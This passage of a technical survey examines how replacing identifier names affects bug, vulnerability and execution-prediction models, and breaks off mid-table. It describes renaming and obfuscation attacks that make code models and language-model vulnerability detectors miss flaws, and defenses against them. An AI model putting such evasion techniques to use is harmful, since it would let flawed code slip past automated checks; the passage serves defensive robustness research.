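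## Bug and vulnerability detection without informative names

Clone detectors lose little accuracy without names because anonymized code keeps its structure. How much accuracy a bug detector loses depends on the type of bug. Anonymization leaves some bugs visible in the data flow, which is where each value comes from and where the program uses it, but it hides bugs that are visible only because a name conflicts with how the code uses it.

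### A misread file and a swapped width and height

Chirkova and Troshin's file-reading example, where the code reads from `myfnm` (the file's name) instead of `myfp` (the open file), contains a data-flow bug. Here is the anonymized code, followed by the correct version:

```python
with open(VAR1) as VAR2:
    VAR3 = VAR1.read()

with open(VAR1) as VAR2:
    VAR3 = VAR2.read()
```

The faulty version opens a file, never uses it, and calls `read` on the value it passed to `open`. That is suspicious whatever names the variables have. Only a scheme like `UNK`, which makes the two versions identical, would hide the bug.

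Das, Aman and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations*, give an example of a bug that only names reveal. The function `resize_image` expects a width and then a height, but a programmer passes the height first. Suppose `resize_image` comes from a library and the call is inside a small function:

```python
def shrink(img_width, img_height):
    return resize_image(img_height, img_width)
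```

After anonymization, this becomes:

```python
def FUN1(VAR1, VAR2):
    return resize_image(VAR2, VAR1)
```

The call reverses the order of the parameters, which might look like evidence of a bug. But another programmer could have written this correct function:

```python
def shrink(img_height, img_width):
    return resize_image(img_width, img_height)
```

The correct and buggy versions of `shrink` have the same anonymized text because they are consistent renamings of each other. Any detector that receives only this text must be wrong about one of them, and better placeholders or more training cannot help. The detector could identify the bug only if it also received other code, such as a caller that passes a library's `image.width` field as the first argument.

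As Pradel and Sen (2018) point out in *DeepBugs*, popular bug-finding tools such as FindBugs mostly ignore names. These tools are therefore already largely immune to renaming, and they miss bugs like the swapped width and height.

### Finding misused variables

Chirkova and Troshin (2021) trained transformers to find misused variables in code with and without names. The network receives a whole function and must either point to the wrong variable and to another place where the right one occurs, or answer that there is no bug. Accuracy is the share of faulty functions for which both places are correct, so it doesn't measure how often the network reports a bug in correct code.

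The functions came from public collections of Python and JavaScript files. Chirkova and Troshin inserted the bugs by copying a randomly chosen variable into another random place. They removed duplicate files and functions, and put all of each GitHub user's code in either the training or the test data. The test data contained about 231,000 Python examples and 108,000 JavaScript examples, with up to six versions of each function.

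They also trained networks for two other tasks. These are the results, with all scores multiplied by 100:

| Task and score | Python, names | Python, placeholders | JavaScript, names | JavaScript, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse, accuracy | 81.59 | 81.71 | 75.60 | 78.47 |
| Function naming, F1 | 35.73 | 25.26 | 24.62 | 13.66 |
| Code completion, MRR | 54.59 | 58.76 | 64.20 | 60.82 |

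Removing names didn't change how well the network found misused variables in Python, and it improved the score by almost 3 points in JavaScript. The placeholders also replaced library function names, strings and numbers, so the input didn't contain words like `open` and `read`.

Replacing names with placeholders removes information, yet it made the task easier here because the network with names received about a quarter of the names and other values as `UNK`. As a result, it often couldn't tell two rare variables apart. The network with placeholders could always distinguish them.

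The 2020 experiments by Chirkova and Troshin provide a fairer baseline. They kept only the most frequent names and replaced the rest either with placeholders numbered by first appearance or with `UNK`. The task and the data were the same, and the table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Frequent names kept | Python, rest numbered | Python, rest `UNK` | JavaScript, rest numbered | JavaScript, rest `UNK` |
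|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.93 | 0.00 | 78.80 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 85.29 | 54.71 | 81.63 | 33.66 |
| 1,000 | 86.76 | 72.36 | 83.05 | 62.87 |
| 10,000 | 87.72 | 79.36 | 82.68 | 73.36 |
| 50,000 | 87.02 | 81.42 | 82.16 | 76.33 |

Numbered placeholders alone did better than 50,000 real names combined with `UNK`. But the best networks used both names and numbers, which leaves them vulnerable to renaming. Compared with these networks, removing every name lowered the score by 5.8 points in Python and 4.3 in JavaScript. These figures are better estimates of the information loss than the zero or negative loss in the 2021 study. Repeat runs varied by about half a point, so the differences are unlikely to be noise.

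The zeros occur because inserting a bug doesn't change the text when every name is `UNK`. About half of the examples are correct, so the network's best answer is always "no bug", and it never finds one.

By the same reasoning, a network that receives only the types of the syntax tree's nodes, such as "assignment", should also score zero, but in the 2021 study one scored 32.44% on Python and 42.56% on JavaScript. Chirkova and Troshin don't explain this. Perhaps inserting a bug sometimes left a trace in the node types, or the scoring differed between the studies. If there was a trace, the 2021 scores are somewhat too high both with and without names.

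Adding placeholders to the node types raised accuracy on Python from 32.44% to 81.71%. So for this task, a name is useful mainly because it distinguishes one variable from another. A name's meaning matters more when other information is missing. When Chirkova and Troshin removed the order and tree structure of the code, accuracy on Python fell to 26.81% with names and 12.41% with placeholders.

These experiments probably understate the value of names for finding real bugs. A randomly inserted variable often has no value yet, or leaves another variable unused. Programmers are more likely to confuse variables with the same type and a similar role, such as a width and a height.

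**When to insert the bug.** In the 2020 experiments, Chirkova and Troshin inserted the bugs before numbering the variables, because inserting them afterwards could leave a gap in the numbers that reveals the bug. For example, replacing the first variable in `open(VAR1) as VAR2` with the second gives `open(VAR2) as VAR2`, but the first variable in correct code is always `VAR1`. The leak is easy to overlook because many bugs don't cause it. Reading from `myfnm` instead of `myfp` leaves no gap, since both variables have already appeared. Random placeholders, which Chirkova and Troshin used in the 2021 study, avoid the problem.

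Replacing names with placeholders hurt function naming much more than bug detection, reducing its F1 by 29% in Python and 45% in JavaScript. The loss for code2vec was only about 10%, probably because its input still included the names of called methods. For a word-counting function called `get_dictionary`, the network with names predicted `get dict` and the one without predicted `get all`. Deleting the placeholders as well left the second network's F1 on Python almost unchanged, at 25.25, so it seems to have made little use of the functions' algorithms.

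In code completion, placeholders helped in Python and hurt in JavaScript. As with variable misuse, a mixture of frequent names and numbered placeholders did best. In Python, it reached an MRR of 65.25, compared with 55.07 for the best version that used `UNK`.

Chirkova and Troshin also averaged the predictions of two networks, one trained with names and one without. On variable misuse in Python, this combination reached 86.72%, compared with 82.80% for two networks trained with names. Averaging is an easy way to gain accuracy, but renaming can still change the predictions because one of the networks receives the names.

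### DeepBugs and other detectors that need names

Pradel and Sen built DeepBugs to find bugs that can only be detected from names, so anonymization should degrade its performance far more. One real bug it found was in Angular.js, a popular JavaScript library. A function with the parameters `delay` and `fn` called `setTimeout(delay, fn)`, although `setTimeout` expects the function first and the delay second.

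To learn about such bugs, DeepBugs collects calls with at least two arguments from existing code. For each call, it records the name of the called function, the names of the first two arguments and a few other details. It treats the original call as correct and makes a faulty copy by swapping the two arguments. It then turns each name into a vector with Word2Vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. Names that probably mean the same, such as `err` and `error`, therefore tend to get similar vectors. Finally, a small neural network learns to distinguish the original calls from the swapped ones.

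DeepBugs correctly classified 94.70% of original calls and calls with swapped arguments in JavaScript files it hadn't trained on. Two related detectors, for wrong operators and wrong operands, reached 92.21% and 89.06% accuracy. Pradel and Sen inspected the 50 strongest warnings from each detector on unmodified code. Of the 50 warnings about swapped arguments, 23 identified real bugs.

No published study seems to have tested DeepBugs on anonymized code. Pradel and Sen replaced the learned vectors with random ones, and accuracy on swapped arguments fell only to 93.88%. This removed the information about which names are similar, but not the names themselves. Each name still had its own vector, so the network could learn that `width` usually comes before `height`.

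Actual anonymization would probably stop DeepBugs from giving any warnings. According to *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020), which describes a rival detector, DeepBugs gives a warning only if the names of the function and both arguments are among its 10,000 most frequent names. Placeholders wouldn't qualify. Retraining it on placeholders would hardly help with swapped arguments, because it looks at the call but not the surrounding code, and nothing in a call like `resize_image(VAR7, VAR4)` shows which variable is the width.

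DeepBugs also needs names for some bugs that are visible in the data flow. In one loop, a programmer wrote `2%i==0` instead of `i%2==0` to pick out every other item. DeepBugs can find this mistake because the name `i` usually means a loop counter. A detector that processed the whole loop could identify the counter without its name, because `VAR1` goes up by one each time. The loss from anonymization therefore depends on how much code the detector examines as well as on the bug.

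Even without an attack, unhelpful names cause errors. DeepBugs wrongly flagged `cs[i].width + each` because `each` is an odd name for a number added to a width. Pradel and Sen found that poor variable names were the main reason for false alarms.

**Comparing arguments with parameters.** A much simpler detector checks whether the name of each argument resembles the name of the parameter that receives it. Das and colleagues tested a version that splits names into words and computes

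$$\mathrm{sim}(a,p)=\frac{|\mathrm{common}(a,p)|+|\mathrm{common}(p,a)|}{|\mathrm{words}(a)|+|\mathrm{words}(p)|}$$

where $a$ is the argument, $p$ the parameter, and $\mathrm{common}$ the set of words that occur in both. The argument `img_width` and the parameter `width` have one word in common out of two and one, so their similarity is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. For `img_height` and `width` it is 0. The detector reports a swap unless the average over both arguments exceeds 0.5.

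On Python code, the detector caught 94.5% of calls with swapped arguments but also flagged 31% of correct calls. If placeholders such as `VAR3` and `VAR4` replaced the arguments' names, the similarity would be 0 in either order, and the detector would flag every call.

Das and colleagues' detector, BugProbe, uses the words around a function call and the earlier lines that mention each argument. It doesn't need the parameter names, which is useful in Python, where the team found that 89% of calls go to a function defined in another file. On a test with artificially swapped arguments, its accuracy was 91.1%, against 81.8% for a Python version of DeepBugs. On 55 real bugs and their corrected versions, BugProbe's accuracy was 80.9% and DeepBugs' was 53.6%, little better than guessing.

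BugProbe takes in more code than DeepBugs, but its input is largely names. Das and colleagues didn't test it on anonymized code, but they found that the bugs it missed typically involved generic names such as `a`, `b`, `val` and `data`. This is the closest thing to a test with uninformative names, though they don't say how many of the missed bugs had such names.

The results on artificial bugs may also be inflated. Das and colleagues removed near-duplicate files but split the data by file, so code from one project, with its typical names, could be in both the training and the test data. They also collected the words around each argument before swapping the two sets. Like inserting a bug after numbering the variables, this can produce combinations that would never occur in real faulty code. The real bugs are a better test in this respect, but there are only 55, and they come from projects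 that also supplied training data.

### Vulnerability detection

Security flaws can also be visible in the data flow or only in the names. If a C function copies its input into a 16-character buffer with `strcpy`, the anonymized code still contains `strcpy` and the number 16, so the missing length check remains visible. But if a function checks `is_logged_in` where it should check `is_admin`, the condition becomes something like `if VAR2`, which no longer shows that the function checks the wrong variable.

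Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested a vulnerability classifier on rewritten code, then fine-tuned it on such code, and finally put an anonymizer in front of it to replace all function and variable names. The classifier was a version of the language model LLaMA 3.2 with 1.23 billion weights that had already been fine-tuned on anonymized C and C++ functions.

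| Classifier | Test code | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | anonymized, not attacked | 66% | 66% |
| Original | attacked | 60% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned on attacked code | attacked | 65% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned, with anonymizer | attacked, then anonymized | 64% | 63% |

Gonçalves concludes that the anonymizer makes the classifier immune to renaming and slightly lowers its accuracy. The immunity follows from how the system works, provided the anonymizer catches every name. The table doesn't show how much removing names lowers accuracy, because even the test code in the first row had no original names.

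The attack doesn't isolate the effect of names either. The fall in F1 from 66% to 59% also reflects added dead code, `for` loops turned into `while` loops, reversed comparisons and rewritten constants. The attack replaced function names and half of the variable names with placeholders rather than misleading names, and it didn't search for names that would fool the model.

The final drop from 65% to 63% comes closest to showing that anonymization lowers accuracy. But the classifier was fine-tuned on code that had lost half of its variable names, and it scored 65% on such code and 63% on code that had lost all of them. Some of the drop may therefore be due to distribution shift. It could also be chance, since the test set had only about 1,000 functions and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

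The thesis also cites an F1 of 47% for NatGen, an earlier model tested on the dataset from which Gonçalves's data comes. The comparison doesn't show that removing names helps, because Gonçalves used a balanced set and NatGen's was probably not balanced. NatGen had an accuracy of 92% despite its low F1, which suggests that very few of its test functions were vulnerable.

Duplicates are another possible problem. The cleaned dataset excludes nearly identical functions whose labels disagreed, but Gonçalves doesn't mention removing those with the same label. Such copies could be in both the training and test data, and anonymization creates more of them.

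In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) tested simple classifiers, without retraining them, on functions in which every identifier had been replaced with the same placeholder. One classifier used the words and symbols in the code, alone and in pairs. Another used only five measurements, including the number of lines and the depth of nesting. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when vulnerable functions rank above safe ones. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of functions that are vulnerable.

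| Classifier | Same projects, original | Same projects, placeholder | New project, original | New project, placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and pairs | 0.638 | 0.527 | 0.423 | 0.433 |
| Five measurements | 0.638 | 0.550 | 0.434 | 0.461 |
| Random ranking | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.426 | 0.426 |

When the test functions came from the same projects as the training data, replacing the names lowered the first classifier's score by 0.111. But it also lowered the second classifier's score by 0.088, even though that classifier doesn't use names. Renaming shouldn't change the number of lines or the depth of nesting, so the procedure must have changed something else. It also replaced library names and words inside strings and comments. So the drop of 0.111 doesn't reliably measure how much the first classifier needed names.

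In the other test, Chiu trained the classifiers on one project, FFmpeg, and tested them on another, QEMU. Their scores rose slightly without names. Chiu suggests that names specific to one project mislead a classifier when it is tested on another. That is plausible, but the scores with original names were close to those of a random ranking, so the classifiers had hardly any skill that misleading names could have reduced.

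**Language models.** *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on code in four programming languages with 19 kinds of rewriting, one of which replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones. Some rewrites made the models miss flaws, while others helped them find flaws, which the researchers attribute to removing misleading clues. The most harmful rewrites mixed in a second programming language or turned the program into instructions for a custom interpreter, and an anonymizer can't undo either. Models with fewer than 8 billion weights were noticeably less stable than larger ones. These conclusions cover all the rewrites together, so they don't show how much the models depend on names.

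Measuring how much information is lost without names would require training the same vulnerability classifier on the same functions with and without them, and none of these experiments does that. The benefit of anonymization under attack is easier to estimate. The ALERT attack lowers CodeBERT's accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities from about 64% to about 30%. Even if anonymization lowered accuracy by 5 points, it would still improve overall accuracy once attacks made up more than about 15% of the inputs.

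A detector that resists renaming may still not recognize the flaw itself. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on code they had changed in ways that either kept or removed the features that make it vulnerable. When the features remained, only about 2% of the changes altered a prediction. When they were removed, the detectors still classified the code as vulnerable about 84% of the time. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of names.

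## Execution prediction, type inference and code completion without names

In execution prediction, a model has to work out the result of a program without running it. This result almost never depends on the identifier names, whereas a good summary may need a fact that only the names contain. For example, `price_drop(80, 60)` returns 20, and so does `FUN1(80, 60)` after anonymization. Models still tend to do worse when the names are removed.

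One reason is that a name can save work. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that calls a method named `binomialCoefficient` with the numbers 3 and 2. A language model recognized the name, recalled what a binomial coefficient is, and answered 3. After the researchers renamed the method and added useless code, the model went through the loop step by step and again answered 3. Without the name, a model has more chances to make a mistake, but it can still work out the answer. Relying on the name is also risky, because the formula would still have given 3 if the loop had contained a bug.

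Losing evidence is worse. Consider this function:

```python
def show(user_ids):
    print(user_ids)
```

The parameter's name suggests a list of numbers. If `VAR1` replaces it, nothing else in the function indicates the type, so no model can infer it from the function alone. More reasoning or a stronger model can help when the name is only a shortcut to something the rest of the code also shows, but here the missing information has to come from outside the function.

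### Four ways to rename the same programs

Le and colleagues, who found that summaries of classes got much worse without names, also tested execution prediction. They chose programs with many branches, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and renamed each program in four ways:

- placeholders such as `var1`
- strings of look-alike characters, which are easy to confuse
- terms from an unrelated field, such as `glucagon_d6`
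- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers

The models answered each question five times. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Programs | Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
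| | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Placeholders lowered accuracy by an average of about 4 points on ClassEval and 7 on LiveCodeBench. The drop varied widely between models. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 lost 15 points and DeepSeek V3 lost less than one.

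The samples are small. With 37 programs, each accounts for 2.7 points, so Llama 4's 2.3-point gain on ClassEval is less than the effect of one program changing from wrong to right. Asking a model five times averages out the randomness in its answers but doesn't make the sample of programs any larger.

Misleading names did the most damage in summarization but the least on LiveCodeBench, where they lowered scores by about 3 points on average, compared with 14 for look-alike names. A model that traces a program has to keep track of which value belongs to which variable, and `compute_max` is easy to tell apart from other names even if its meaning is wrong. That would explain the larger drop with look-alike names, and perhaps some of the drop with `var1` and `var2`, which differ by one character.

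How easily names can be told apart doesn't fully explain the results, because medical terms are also easy to tell apart, yet they lowered scores on LiveCodeBench by 9 points. Medical terms are unusual in programs, so the models may have had little practice with such code. Unfamiliarity could also explain why placeholders lowered performance more on the contest solutions than on the classes, even though the short names in contest solutions carried little meaning.

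### Remembered answers

Le and colleagues think it more likely that the models had seen these programs in training and memorized the results. Familiar names would then help a model reproduce the answer, and renaming would remove that help.

To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs for each program, chosen so that the correct output differed from the one in the dataset. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, where a match could easily be a coincidence. Then they counted how often a model gave the dataset's output instead of the correct one.

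| Model and programs | Original names | Look-alikes | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3, LiveCodeBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3, ClassEval | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Look-alike names caused more errors overall, but the old outputs became rarer. This is good evidence that some recall happens, because the old outputs should have become more common if they were just accidental errors.

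It is weaker evidence that lost recall *causes* the drop in accuracy. For GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, misleading names nearly eliminated the old outputs but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Look-alike names eliminated fewer of the old outputs but lowered accuracy by 14 points. If lost recall were the main cause, the misleading names should have lowered accuracy more. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, and it still lost 7.5 points with look-alike names. A model might remember an answer and use it only when the input matches, which this test wouldn't detect. But that wouldn't explain why the two kinds of renaming affected GPT-4o so differently. The test also didn't include plain placeholders, the condition that matters most for anonymization.

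The researchers released their renamed classes as a benchmark, ClassEval-Obf, meant to measure execution prediction without help from names. A low score could still reflect confusable or unfamiliar names rather than poor reasoning about programs. Because the renamed versions are fixed and public, later models can memorize them too.

### Recovering the answer without the names

The experiment by Rong and colleagues shows more directly that a drop can occur while all the evidence is still in the code. They gave models Java programs with a check on the result, such as whether a function returns 3 for a certain input, and asked whether the check was true or false. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, they report the effect of renaming on its own:

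| Programs | Original names | Renamed | Renamed, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 76.49% | 40.20% | 78.30% |
| CruxEval-X | 83.11% | 74.51% | 85.48% |

The last column comes from a method called CodeSteer, which changes how the model distributes its attention but doesn't retrain it or restore any names. An analysis of the program first finds the parts that depend on the input and also affect the output. Each token $k$ gets a relevance $p_k$, which is higher if it belongs to one of those parts. While the model writes its answer, CodeSteer changes the attention $A(k)$ that the model pays to each token:

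$$\tilde A(k)=\frac{A(k)\,(p_k+\varepsilon)^{\beta}}{\sum_j A(j)\,(p_j+\varepsilon)^{\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two tokens each get half of the attention and have relevances of 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta=1$, their shares become about 80% and 20%. CodeSteer makes this change in roughly a quarter of the attention heads (the units that compute attention) in some of the model's later layers.

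The names were still missing, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information already in the renamed program. The steered scores are slightly higher than those for the original code, but this doesn't show that renaming helps, because steering might raise the scores on the original code too.

The score of 40.20% is strange, however, because guessing between true and false would give 50%. Lack of information alone would move the score towards 50%, so the model probably leaned towards the wrong answer or often failed to give a valid one. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relied on the names.

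CodeSteer's analysis follows values through the program and doesn't use the meaning of names. A developer could apply it after canonicalization without weakening the guarantee against renaming.

### Newer reasoning models

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested three more recent models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. They replaced all identifiers with names drawn at random from 50 large Python projects, choosing common names more often. These names are familiar but irrelevant, so the test is closer to mildly misleading names than to placeholders. The researchers also tried other changes separately, which turned out to be important:

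| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.24% | 97.20% | 99.24% |
| The names | 75.75% | 93.88% | 98.37% |
| Other details of the code, such as the kind of loop | 76.40% | 87.92% | 95.79% |
| The inputs | 79.61% | 96.61% | 99.36% |
| Only the prompt | 76.17% | 97.08% | 99.42% |

(The last two rows cover a subset of 684 functions, on which the models' original scores were almost the same as in the first row.)

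The 23-point drop in GPT-5.2's accuracy between the first two rows can't be taken as the effect of renaming, because accuracy fell by about as much when the functions and inputs stayed the same and only the prompt changed. The new prompt asked the model to keep track of types and to consider whether the code would raise an error. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which explains only a small part of this second drop. Perhaps the model had memorized the benchmark in its exact published form, or perhaps some setting differed between the runs.

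Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point when the names changed, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Eleven smaller open-weight models lost between 1 and 7 points each. So the names in short functions seem nearly unnecessary for a strong reasoning model to predict the output.

That may not hold for harder programs. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the strongest model setting predicted 93.0% of final outputs correctly for shorter inputs but only 77.0% for longer ones. It scored below 66% when it had to predict the program's state partway through. Shortcuts could matter more when tracing is this difficult, but there seem to be no published tests that rename variables in such programs.

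### People and models on the same functions

People can lose shortcuts too. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. The students filled in an online questionnaire and could take notes on paper, but they weren't allowed to run the code or look anything up. Each student answered 12 questions and saw each function in only one version. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same 20 functions to seven small language models. These are the percentages of correct answers in the conditions that changed only names:

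| Who answered | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, both languages | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Students, Python | 37.5 | 52.5 | 50.0 |
| Students, JavaScript | 43.3 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

The two models in the table are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The other five got less than a quarter of the answers right in every condition, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of names.

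Uninformative names hardly affected either reasoning model, while misleading names lowered their accuracy by 12 and 11 points. Most of the drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. The models seem to use names as a shortcut, since they traced the code about as well without useful names but false names could still mislead them.

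The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function's own name with something neutral like `myFunct` in every condition except the misleading one. The "original" code therefore lacked what is often its most informative name, which makes the loss from uninformative names look smaller. The misleading versions also added a false function name, so they changed more than the uninformative versions did. The scores are also averages over 21 prompts, some of which severely limited how much the models could write.

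The small overall change among the students combines opposite effects in the two languages. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty assumptions. For one function, students who saw the original names gave the right words but forgot that the function returns them as a list, and students who saw names like `var_bc5a` did better. Their explanation may be right, but each percentage for a single language is based on only 47 to 67 answers about ten functions, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points even if every answer is independent. The researchers also used a different renaming tool for each language.

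Students took about 140 seconds on average to answer with the original code and about a minute longer with the altered versions. With misleading names, correct answers tended to take longer than incorrect ones, whereas in most other conditions they were faster. Slowing down apparently helped students notice that the names were wrong. The most experienced students were right 56% of the time with misleading names, compared with 40% with the original ones, though each condition had only a few dozen answers. None of the models showed a similar improvement.

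### Type inference when the code is enough

Shen and colleagues tested whether models need a variable's name to infer its type when the code shows the type without it. From 217 Python projects, they selected 317 variables whose types follow from the nearby code. In `totals = {}`, for example, the variable holds a dictionary whatever its name is. They deleted comments and type annotations that would reveal the type, and asked three models to choose among 15 types.

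Each variable appeared with its own name, a placeholder, and a name that usually belongs to a different type. No other names changed. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Placeholder | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

None of the differences from the results with original names was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did better with misleading names than with placeholders, which is hard to explain and may not mean much. These are older models, and renaming hurt the same two GPT models far more when they wrote summaries.

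The test is too small to rule out a loss of two or three points. It is also easy, because most of the variables had simple types and all the surrounding names, which an anonymizer would also replace, stayed in place. By design, it excludes cases like `user_ids` in the function `show`, where the name is the only evidence of the type. The result supports anonymization for variables whose types are clear from the code, but it doesn't show how much type inference would lose on ordinary code.

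### Code completion

Code completion can involve both kinds of loss. The existing code limits what can come next, but the purpose of an unfinished function may be clear only from its name. Shen and colleagues tested this with HumanEval problems. They removed the task description, gave each model the function's first line and the beginning of a correct solution, had it write the rest, and ran the finished function to see whether it worked.

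| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93 | 61.42 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 52.28 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

With placeholders, three models lost 2 to 4 points and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 gained 3. That gain probably isn't a real benefit of removing names, because it amounts to about five problems at most. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and Shen and colleagues used only those with long enough solutions. It is clearer that placeholders did much less harm than misleading names, which lowered scores by 11 to 29 points.

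One problem shows what the models had to go on. The function `mean_absolute_deviation` measures how far numbers lie from their average, and the given part of the solution computes that average. Here is the beginning with placeholders:

```python
def func0(para0: list[float]) -> float:
    var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)
```

GPT-3.5-turbo completed this correctly. When the function was named `even_odd_count` instead, the model ignored the average and wrote code to count even and odd numbers. A third version swapped the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation`, and the model returned the average because the variable holding it now had the name of the desired result.

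The two lines in the placeholder version don't show what the function should do with the average, so the name was more than a shortcut. The function could return the average, the variance or the largest deviation. The published example also includes a sample call, in which the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.0. Their average is 2.5 and their mean absolute deviation is 1.0, so the sample call supplied evidence that the placeholders had removed. The model might also have remembered the problem, since HumanEval dates from 2021.

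Translation into another programming language avoids this difficulty, since the model has the complete program. When Wen and colleagues renamed the identifiers in Java programs to `v0`, `v1` and so on, seven models translated an average of 58.2% correctly into Python, compared with 54.1% for the original Java. The increase may have little to do with names, since one of the models did 13 points better on obfuscated code across several languages and kinds of obfuscation. Renaming can still harm individual translations. GPT-4.1 got a loop condition wrong in a binary search after `low`, `high` and `mid` had become `a`, `b` and `c`. It could have copied the condition from the Java code, so the original names were only a shortcut. In completion, if the existing code doesn't show the purpose, a description, a sample call or a test has to supply it.

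## Keeping or restoring part of the names

Good names help a model, but anonymization removes them along with the misleading ones. Several defenses therefore keep some names or add new ones. Such a defense still makes renaming harmless if its output depends only on the canonical form of the program, not on the original names.

Write $h(x)$ for what the model receives after the defense has processed the program $x$. If the defense works from the canonical form alone, then $h(x)=k(c(x))$ for some procedure $k$, and a renaming $g$ changes nothing:

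$$h(g(x))=k(c(g(x)))=k(c(x))=h(x)$$

The reverse also holds. With numbered placeholders, the canonical form is itself a renamed version of the program. If $h$ gives the same output for every renamed version, it gives that output for the canonical form too, so it doesn't need the original names. A defense whose output depends on those names at all therefore leaves the attacker renamings to search through.

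### Keeping frequent names

Chirkova and Troshin kept frequent names and numbered the rest, which helped a network find misused variables. But this scheme doesn't make a model immune to renaming, because an attacker can rename a variable to any name on the list of kept names, and that name will reach the model. Even a list of 100 names allows roughly 100 million different versions of `price_drop`, since each of its four bindings can become either a placeholder or one of the 100 names. An attack like DAMP needs only a handful of tries, and shrinking code2vec's vocabulary hardly made the model more robust.

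A developer can safely keep part of the benefit of names by choosing which ones to keep based on where they are defined, not how often they occur. In `my_y = np.sin(my_x) + my_x`, the name `sin` can stay because a library defines it. The programmer chose the alias `np`, so the anonymizer should replace it with the library's real name, `numpy`. This rule keeps the model immune to renaming because no consistent renaming changes an external name. But it also replaces common local names such as `i` and `index`, which probably account for some of the gain in accuracy.

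### Removing only suspicious names

If a filter removes only the names that look wrong, an attacker can still use any name that passes it. The outlier filter that Yefet and colleagues built has this weakness, and so do more recent filters that use a language model.

*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes EP-Shield, which judges names and repairs them. The researchers ran four renaming attacks against three code models and collected about 50,000 renamed programs that made a model answer wrongly. GPT-4 rated each program's names from 1 to 5, according to whether they fit their roles and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen them. GPT-4 also proposed better names, and the researchers kept the roughly 46,000 repaired programs that the attacked model got right again. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to rate names and propose better ones.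 EP-Shield treats a program that scores 2 or less as attacked and gives it new names.

In one example, a function builds a floating-point number from four bytes. After an attacker renamed `float4` to `F256`, among other changes, the model's summary mentioned "the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield then introduced names such as `calculateFloat`, and the summary became "Calculate a float from four bytes".

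The table shows how often each defense restored CodeBERT's correct answer after a successful attack. The last column shows how often EP-Shield flagged code that nobody had attacked.

| Task | Training on attacked programs | Repair by GPT-4 | Repair by EP-Shield | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
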